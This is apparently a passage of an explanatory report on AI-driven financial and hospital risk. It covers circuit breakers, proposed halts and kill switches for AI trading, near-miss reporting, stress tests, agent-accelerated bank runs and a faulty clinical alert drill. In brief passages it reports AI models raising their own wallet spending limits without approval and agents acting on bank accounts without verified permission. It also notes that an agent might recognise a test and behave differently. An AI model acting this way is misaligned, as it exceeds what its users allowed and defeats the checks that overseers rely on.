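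The Bank's report leaves open whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain the combined behaviour of many AI systems. Jonathan Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that if the Bank found a concern, it would tend to raise it with the firms involved and then with regulators, according to Commons. Such discussions could persuade funds to move their limits apart over several months, but in a sudden crash only controls already in place can act in time.

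### How circuit breakers work

US exchanges have circuit breakers for the whole market and for individual securities. The market-wide ones compare the S&P 500 share index with its previous close. Those for a single security, known as "limit up-limit down", compare its price with its average over the preceding five minutes.

| Trigger | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| S&P 500 falls 7% | Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
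| S&P 500 falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| One security's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that security stops for at least five minutes |

The band is usually 5% either side of the average price for shares in large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95. If buyers don't appear at that price within 15 seconds, trading pauses.

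A trading pause gives patient investors time to find cash and check whether the news justifies the fall in prices. It also gives firms time to find faulty software. In the price loop, new buyers reduce the amplification factor, so a pause can make the eventual fall smaller as well as slower. But a pause also stops people from selling when they need cash, and they may sell sooner if they expect one.

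#### The evidence from crashes

US market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Losses did not reach the 13% trigger on any of those days. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. This is encouraging, but the group's own members operate the mechanism, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. Three of the four halts also came within minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

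The single-stock breakers performed much worse on 24 August 2015. US share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, some of the shares had not started trading and others were paused, so traders couldn't price the baskets or hedge their purchases, and many stopped buying the funds. About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more, compared with about 5% of companies' shares.

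Some pauses interrupted the recovery, because a fund whose price rebounded quickly could hit the top of its price band. The exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered that day because the index did not fall 7%.

China had an even worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January the index fell 5%, then reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it again fell 5%, then reached 7% only a minute or two after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

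The two triggers of China's circuit breaker were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. But the falls also had other causes. Investors were worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and Chinese shares continued to fall later in January without the breaker.

#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

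Economists call a rush to sell before a trading halt the "magnet effect". Hui Chen and colleagues modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who trade with borrowed money can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they reduce them as the market falls towards the trigger. Their sales make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

Studies of real markets disagree about the magnet effect. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated towards their daily upper limits, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limits. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction rather than a ban on trading beyond that price. This difference in design is a plausible explanation, because traders have less reason to hurry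 if they will have a chance to sell within minutes.

Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied single-stock pauses on Nasdaq in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). Pauses tended to break price trends and help the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The common argument that pauses let traders "cool off" therefore has less support than the argument that they give buyers time to work out what a share is worth.

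Overall, the evidence favours circuit breakers with widely spaced triggers, short pauses and an orderly reopening, but it comes mostly from markets where people or conventional programs placed the orders. AI agents might predict more precisely when a trigger is near and sell earlier, or they might use the pause to reassess the news faster than people could. Simulated markets could help compare these possibilities.

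### A market-wide halt on faulty AI models

In her June speech, Breeden also asked whether authorities need a way to restrict or suspend trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI models caused a "market meltdown", and compared this to existing circuit breakers and kill switches. It was one of three remedies she suggested exploring in simulations, along with checking whether markets are resilient enough and building public-policy goals into agents' objectives. She did not say what would trigger this mechanism or who would operate it.

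In Bangkok in October, she called AI a "systemic risk" to the global financial system, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). The solution she discussed there was not a trading halt but "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank whose main systems are paralysed switches to entirely separate ones. The idea of an AI trading halt has therefore not yet become a plan. The Bank has disputed the Treasury Committee's charge in parliament that it is taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, Insurance Journal reports.

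#### Who would trigger it?

An exchange could apply an automatic rule within seconds, but it sees only its own market and doesn't know which models its members use. A regulator could combine information from several markets, though it would need time to decide. Staff of the two US regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the flash crash. A model's supplier might be the first to learn of a fault and could shut the model down, but that would abruptly stop every customer's agent, including those in the middle of a hedge.

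Firms would also have to label their AI orders. EU rules require firms to mark orders that come from an algorithm, but that label covers decades-old programs as well as AI agents. AI orders are hard to define because a person may place an order that an AI system recommended, or an AI system may write the code for a conventional program. If a halt applied only to orders labelled as AI, firms would have an incentive to avoid the label by having a person click "approve" on each order.

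*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests a broader way to control agents. Authorities could require agents to be registered and could withdraw their access to payment networks as a "de facto 'kill switch'". The post argues that enforcement would not have to be perfect, as long as it made unwanted behaviour difficult enough. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. But an access ban suits an unregistered payment agent better than a regulated fund whose agent trades through an ordinary broker.

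#### The case for and against

Existing circuit breakers stop trading whatever the cause, so nobody has to identify which orders come from AI. A halt targeted at AI trading would add the most protection when many firms run the same faulty model. An ordinary pause ends after 15 minutes, and the faulty agents could then resume selling. A targeted halt could keep them out while other investors returned. It could also take effect before prices had fallen far, or in markets with no market-wide breaker. UK share trading, for example, relies on pauses in individual securities, and much bond and currency trading takes place away from exchanges.

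The main risk is that the halt would remove buyers as well as sellers. In the price-loop example, suppose AI agents account for half of the $6bn of forced sales that each 1% fall triggers, and a fifth of the market's capacity to buy. Stopping them lowers the amplification factor to 3/8 and reduces the total fall from 5% to 3.2%. If they instead account for only $1bn of the sales but half of the buying capacity, stopping them raises the factor to 5/5, or 1, and the fall has no limit in the model. An authority would have to know within minutes which case it faced, and it could not work that out from the data it holds today.

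A halt could also leave hedges unfinished at many firms at once, and traders who expected a halt might sell early. An attacker might try to cause a halt by imitating a fault. Trading could move to other countries unless authorities there acted too.

A narrower power looks more useful. An authority could order firms running a particular model version to use their own kill switches to block new orders that increase risk. All other trading would continue. Firms would need to keep up-to-date records linking each trading algorithm to its model version and supplier, which would also help authorities detect monoculture. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judges that agents still have a limited role in important financial functions, so there is time to build those records and test the power before anyone needs it.

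The FCA's plans may provide part of this record. According to Legal 500, the FCA intends to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for AI agents in finance. The framework would cover the agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how they carry out transactions. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

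### Reporting incidents and near-misses

An authority can't stop a fault shared by several firms if each firm keeps its own incident private. On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover major incidents. At the same time, the FCA published its first observations of good and poor practice from firms' AI testing. According to Legal 500, the FCA emphasised knowing who is accountable, with senior managers personally responsible for AI systems, and warned against adding governance only after deployment.

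Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has called for "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up" on AI tools, and for more testing of models before and after release, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent sending a £50 million order that a limit blocked. Near-misses are useful to study because they are more common than disasters. As an illustration, suppose each of 50 firms has two a year, and one in 100 would have become a serious loss if a control had failed. A firm learning only from its own serious losses could wait 50 years for one, while an authority that received every near-miss report would have 100 cases a year to study.

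To reveal a common fault, such reports should give the model version and supplier, any recent change to the agent's instructions or tools, the control that stopped the event, and how long staff took to notice. They should also arrive quickly. Trouble with the same model version at three firms in one morning would be a strong warning, but only if the firms reported it that morning. Firms could provide both speed and detail by sending a short notice immediately and a full report after the investigation.

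Firms may hesitate to report a near-miss to the regulator that can fine them for weak controls. US aviation deals with this by having NASA collect confidential safety reports, since NASA has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator also waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional mistakes. The FCA could offer similar protection for near-misses, though it would have to exclude deliberate misconduct and could not ignore a firm that kept reporting the same fault.

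The number of reports will also be a poor measure of danger, especially at first. It may rise because agents are failing more often, because more firms use them, or because staff have become better at noticing faults. To separate these explanations, the FCA would also need to collect the number of agents in use and the volume of their orders. A firm that runs hundreds of agents and reports no near-misses for a year may have poor monitoring.

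## Writing scenarios and running stress tests

Incident reports help an authority learn from past faults. To prepare for a crisis that hasn't happened yet, an organisation has to invent one, work out what would follow and fix the weaknesses it finds. People often use the names of these exercises interchangeably, but each is designed to answer a different question.

| Exercise | Question it answers | Example from a bank |
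| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | What is most likely to happen? | How much will customers withdraw next month? |
| Scenario | How could a particular crisis unfold? | A rumour spreads on a Friday afternoon, and customers' AI agents start moving money |
| Stress test | Would we survive this shock? | Could the bank pay if customers withdrew 20% of deposits in a day? |
| Reverse stress test | What would it take to break us? | How much would customers have to withdraw before the bank ran out of cash? |

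A scenario should be possible and detailed enough for people to say what they would do, even if it is unlikely. A stress test only covers a shock of a given size, so showing that a bank could pay out 20% of its deposits doesn't establish whether it could pay out 25%. A reverse stress test finds the level of withdrawals at which the bank would fail, but someone has to judge whether withdrawals could reach that level. The bank also needs a drill to find out whether staff could carry out its plan at 3 a.m.

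### Building an exercise

The organisers should start from an outcome they cannot accept, defined by a number and a time period. For the invented fund manager, this might be a £15 million loss in one day. They then work back through the connection table to find what would have to go wrong together to cause it. A loss of that size might take a market crash, a frozen price feed and a broker who doesn't answer the phone. This combination is more likely than it seems, because a crash could overload both the feed and the broker.

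Choosing how severe to make the shock is harder, because a mild one gives testers false confidence and they learn very little from one that ruins everyone. One approach is to apply several of the worst market moves on record at once, then increase them until something fails.

Each participant then says what it would do, without seeing the others' answers. In this first round, participants take the scenario as given, so their answers leave out the effects of their own actions. The organisers add up the answers, estimate those effects and send back a revised scenario.

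Suppose the scenario starts with a 2% fall in share prices, and the funds' planned sales would lower prices by another 1.2%. The amplification factor is 1.2/2, or 0.6, as in the earlier price-loop example. A second round is needed to see whether the factor changes as prices fall further. In that round, the funds respond to a total fall of 3.2%. If their additional sales lower prices by a further 0.72%, the factor is still 0.6 (0.72/1.2). If those sales lower prices by 1.08%, the factor has risen to 0.9, probably because the deeper fall breached more risk limits.

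Finally, the organisers record what will change, who will change it and by when. They should then run the exercise again, because a remedy that helps one participant may hurt another.

### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The best-documented exercise with more than one round is the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, or SWES. In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) calls it the first of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, and Bank staff interviewed about 20 others. The first round began in November 2023 and the second followed in 2024 (Bank of England, *System-wide exploratory scenario*).

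The scenario began with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension and lasted ten trading days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the crisis of autumn 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in March 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaulted. The firms received a daily narrative and the paths of about 40 market prices and indicators, and described how they would respond and why.

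Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or other assets to cover losses on a position. They met most of these by handing over bonds they already held. Problems arose when they tried to rebuild their reserves. Funds that help pension schemes hedge their liabilities asked the schemes for £16.5 billion of new capital. Many schemes raised it by withdrawing money from corporate bond funds, which then had to sell about £7 billion of assets.

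Not all of those sales were in sterling, but other firms were selling corporate bonds too. The banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank concluded this market could "jump to illiquidity", meaning sellers arrive so much faster than buyers that prices have to fall rapidly.

The gilt market absorbed the sales, but only narrowly. They used up 70% of what banks were willing to buy before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Sales of another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

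The exercise also showed that firms misjudged what others would do. Many expected to borrow more through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. Banks would renew existing loans for almost all the participating clients but would increase lending to fewer than 20% of them. A client testing itself alone would have assumed the money was available. *The SWES* (Foulger, 2024), a speech on the results, describes how behaviour that is rational for each participant can combine to create risk.

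For the second round, the Bank increased the shock to corporate bonds and worsened the conditions for borrowing and hedging. Most banks then cut the amount of corporate bonds they would hold by at least 20%. The total fell only slightly because a few banks kept their amounts the same or raised them, which left the market dependent on even fewer buyers.

These results are the firms' stated intentions, and the Bank warns that decision-makers might be more cautious in a real crisis. The sample also leaned towards large firms. Results can become outdated quickly. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market on 31 October 2023, the date the exercise used for firms' positions, but became large net borrowers during 2024. The findings about who relies on whom will probably stay accurate for longer than the amounts.

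A similar exercise for AI agents would need much shorter time steps. The firms in the SWES responded day by day, but the steepest part of the 2010 flash crash took less than five minutes.

### The dispute over AI stress tests

On 20 January 2026, parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow says that neither regulator was running such tests for cyberattacks or market shocks, and that regulators described their approach to AI as reactive.

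In the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) disputed the committee's phrase "wait and see". She wrote that the Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes from AI and would use this work in its stress tests, including system-wide exercises, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. The Bank was also simulating trading agents and adding AI to its tests of cyber resilience. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* traces the idea of AI stress tests partly to the Bank itself, citing a speech Breeden gave in October 2024 and a report by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025.

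By late November, progress depended on the kind of shock.

| Shock | What the Bank and others had done or planned |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks and outages | An industry-wide simulation of a cloud outage in October; an exercise for the authorities in December; a scenario involving the most advanced AI in the Bank's 2027 operational stress test |
| A fall in AI share prices | An estimate of the damage to the UK economy; a fall in AI valuations as part of the current system-wide exercise on private markets |
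| Trading agents that react alike | Simulations, including Project Logos; a possible role in the next system-wide exercise |

The first row comes from Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which also reports that 88% of firms in the Bank and FCA survey expected the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The December exercise will examine how authorities would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once.

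In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). That scenario is about the price of AI shares, so it would be just as relevant if no bank or fund used AI.

The work in the last row is closest to the committee's request and has made the least progress. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says AI was one option for the next system-wide exercise and nobody had made a decision. The current exercise will finish in 2027.

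The Bank is therefore right that it has not just waited, but it has not yet announced a market stress test in which firms report how their own AI agents would behave. It can reasonably argue that few agents trade on their own today, so a test now would collect mostly guesses. But the SWES took 17 months from launch to final report, so if the Bank waits until agents are common, the results may come more than a year too late.

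### Can firms say how their agents would react?

A more basic objection to such a test is that firms may be unable to say how they would react. A pension scheme in the SWES could consult its managers and its written list of what to sell first. A fund whose agent is a language model has no such list, and the agent may react differently to a small change in wording. The authority could end up combining guesses that 50 firms had presented with confidence.

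A firm can run its AI agent through the scenario many times in a test environment and report how often the agent sold and how much, instead of giving a single answer. This is better than a manager's guess, though the agent might recognise the test and behave differently, and its supplier might replace the model before a real crisis.

The authority would also have to combine the firms' answers correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 agents sells £20 million in 10% of its runs and nothing in the rest. The average total is £100 million. If the agents behave independently, the total will exceed £200 million less than 1% of the time. If they always act together, they will sell £1 billion 10% of the time. The firms' individual reports would be identical in both cases, so the authority also needs to know which agents share a model, and should ideally run the agents against one another.

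Firms can also report their hard limits, which do not depend on the model's output. If the invented agent has to sell when its measured risk passes £2 million, the manager can calculate the forced sale without running the agent. Shared risk limits seem to cause much of the market-wide selling, so these answers would be useful even if the others were unreliable.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the totals as forecasts, but the test is still worth running. Human firms were wrong about each other in the SWES too, and the exercise was useful because it exposed their mistakes. A firm that finds it can't predict its agent's behaviour within a reasonable range has also learned something important, and it should probably tighten the agent's limits before the next crisis.

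### When customers' agents run on a bank

In November 2026, Governor Barr warned that customers' own AI agents could speed up bank runs. In his example, an agent detects a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and moves the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr was giving his personal view. He also said that large banks already see agents trying to act on accounts without verifiable permission, but he gave no figures.

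Consider an illustrative bank with £10 billion of deposits and £2.5 billion of liquid assets, which are cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash. The money that leaves is

withdrawals = deposits × share that agents control × share of that money they move

If agents control 30% of the bank's £10 billion in deposits and move 80% of that share within an hour, withdrawals total £2.4 billion (£10 billion × 0.3 × 0.8). The bank survives with £0.1 billion to spare, and the table shows how small that margin is.

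| Share of deposits that agents control | Withdrawals in an hour | Liquid assets left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | £2.0 billion | £0.5 billion |
| 30% | £2.4 billion | £0.1 billion |
| 35% | £2.8 billion | £0.3 billion short |

In a reverse stress test, the bank sets withdrawals equal to its liquid assets and solves for the agents' share. The breaking point is 2.5/(10 × 0.8), or 31.25%. The bank may struggle to tell how close it is to that point, because a customer's agent can log in with the customer's own password.

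The bank passes the 30% case only if other customers don't react to it. After the first hour, £7.6 billion of deposits remain and the bank has £0.1 billion to pay them with. If the news leads other customers to withdraw 1.4% of those deposits, the bank runs out of money. A second round would include their reaction and test what happens if the bank raises its interest rate to keep deposits. Some agents might stay for the better rate, while others might treat the sudden rise as a sign of trouble.

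The speed of the outflow is a further problem. At £2.4 billion an hour, £40 million leaves every minute. If only £1.5 billion of the liquid assets is cash at the central bank and the rest is gilts, the cash lasts about 38 minutes. The bank then has to sell the gilts or borrow against them through repo, but most banks in the SWES were reluctant to lend more that way. The central bank may lend, but the bank needs to have the paperwork and collateral ready.

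#### Comparison with Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors in California. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, in September 2008 customers of Washington Mutual took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion, around 9% of its deposits.

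In the illustrative run, 24% of deposits leave in one hour, almost the same share that left SVB in a day. If the SVB withdrawals were spread over ten hours, the agents would be about ten times as fast. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* points out that phone banking and social media sped up the run on SVB, and that agents would remove the delay that remains while people decide.

SVB was unusual, though, because more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of its customers knew one another or shared the same investors. An ordinary bank's customers are less alike, and the UK's deposit insurance scheme protects up to £120,000 per person at each bank, so most of them have little to fear from a failure. But insurance doesn't stop an agent from moving money for a higher interest rate, and agents built on the same model could lead unrelated customers to move their money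 at the same time, as SVB's did.

International liquidity rules make much milder assumptions. They require large banks to be able to survive 30 days of stress, and the assumed withdrawals start at 3% for the most stable household deposits and 10% for less stable ones. Those assumptions suit human customers reasonably well. The example doesn't establish that the rules are too weak, because its 30% and 80% are invented and there is no public figure for how much money agents control today.

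#### What the bank could change

Barr wants banks to authenticate agents strictly, check the customer's consent for each action and limit what agents can do. Requiring customers to approve each transfer would slow a run to roughly human speed, but it would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

Another option is to cap the amount agents can move each hour at 20% of the money they control. Withdrawals would then be £0.6 billion an hour, and the £1.5 billion of cash would last two and a half hours. But as with a circuit breaker, agents that expect a cap might move money out earlier. The bank would also have to explain to customers why they can't use their own money.

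The bank should enforce any cap itself. BTC-ECHO, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on digital-currency wallets without human approval in research by Cornell Tech and Yale. A bank account works differently, but the result is a good reason not to rely on limits that the agent can change.

The bank can also rehearse borrowing. The Federal Reserve's review of SVB, which Barr led, found that in 2022 SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed. A small test loan every few months would reveal a missing document or an unavailable signatory at little cost.

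### A faulty alert in a winter surge

For the invented hospital, the unacceptable outcome might be that several patients a day deteriorate without anyone noticing. The organisers work back from this to the company that supplies the alert to 15 hospitals in the region. One night in January, the company installs an update that treats missing blood results as normal. Unlike the CrowdStrike update, it doesn't crash any computers. The figures here are illustrative.

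**Detection.** The winter surge has raised the number of inpatients to 440 and serious deteriorations from five to eight a day. The old version would have sent 32 alerts a day and flagged 6.4 of the eight patients on average. The new version sends 20 alerts and flags four. Twenty a day is usual, so the hospital's control chart shows nothing wrong.

The hospital's stopping rule checks each set of 50 deteriorations and has about a 98% chance of catching a drop in sensitivity to 50%, but 50 deteriorations take more than six days to accumulate. By then the alert has missed about 15 patients whom the old version would have flagged, or about 225 across 15 similar hospitals. Running a set of stored cases through every new version before it goes live could expose the fault in minutes. The exercise should establish whether the supplier tells the hospital about updates early enough to run this check.

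Staff can immediately silence an alert that fires too often. This alert instead misses half of the deteriorating patients, but it still flags the other half, so switching it off before the paper charts are in use would make things worse. The duty manager should first warn every ward that a patient without an alert may still be in danger, then start the paper charts and switch the alert off ward by ward. Going back to the old version of the alert would be better, if the contract and the software allow it.

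**Fallback staffing.** Suppose nurses score each patient on paper four times a day, and each score takes one extra minute. For 440 patients, this takes about 29 nurse-hours a day. Nurses save five hours by no longer answering 20 alerts, so the hospital needs about 24 more nurse-hours a day, or two extra 12-hour shifts. It may need more if staff have lost some of their skill at spotting deterioration unaided.

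In the first round of the exercise, each hospital expects to cover two shifts a day easily by calling the local staffing agency, and plans to send some ambulances to its neighbours. In the second round, the organisers reveal that all 15 hospitals had the same plan. Together they need 30 shifts a day, but the agency has 12 nurses free and the neighbours are full. The hospitals could agree in advance how to share the nurses, and each could decide which planned operations it would postpone.

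**Restart.** Even if the supplier says it has fixed the fault, the hospital should run the stored cases again, then run the new version silently for a few days while nurses keep using the charts. Three days would include about 24 deteriorations, which is enough to detect a gross fault but would measure a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 16 percentage points. The alert should then return on only a few wards at first. Staff also have to enter the paper scores into the electronic records, or the restarted model will have a gap of several days in its data. The 15 hospitals should restart on different days, so that a second fault doesn't reach them all at once.

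### What downtime drills reveal

Hospitals already practise for the loss of their computer systems, and US government safety guides for electronic records recommend a drill at least once a year. Most of the evidence for these drills comes from real outages. US government inspectors reported in 2016 that almost all hospitals had a written plan for losing their electronic records. More than half had had an unplanned outage in the previous year, and about a quarter of those said it had delayed patients' care.

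Staff don't always follow a plan. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 safety reports and found 76 that described incidents during electronic records outages. Nearly half of the 76 involved laboratory tests. In 46%, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 28%. Staff rarely file a report when everything goes well, so these reports probably overstate how often procedures fail.

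A later study by the same group found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average during downtime at one hospital, though incomplete paper records make this figure uncertain. Interviews at a second hospital traced many delays to incorrect paperwork and wrongly performed steps, which practice could plausibly correct.

The evidence that drills improve real responses is weaker. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that the exercises exposed gaps in plans and left participants feeling better prepared. But feeling prepared is weak evidence of responding better. No well-known trial has compared patient outcomes at hospitals that do and don't hold downtime drills.

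Ordinary drills also skip the hardest part of the winter scenario, which is noticing the failure, because they usually begin with an announcement that the system is down. In 2019, Christian Dameff and colleagues described simulations in which clinicians treated patients whose medical devices had been hacked, and did not realise that a faulty device was causing the symptoms. Clinicians would probably find it just as hard to notice that an alert had become less sensitive.

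A hospital can test this in the same way as the stalled laboratory feed, by introducing the fault unannounced on a copy of the system. The organisers should measure how long staff take to notice the fault, to reach someone with the authority to switch the alert off, and to score every patient on paper. At least one drill should last a whole night shift, because a two-hour exercise on a weekday afternoon could miss problems such as the ward running out of charts at 4 a.m.
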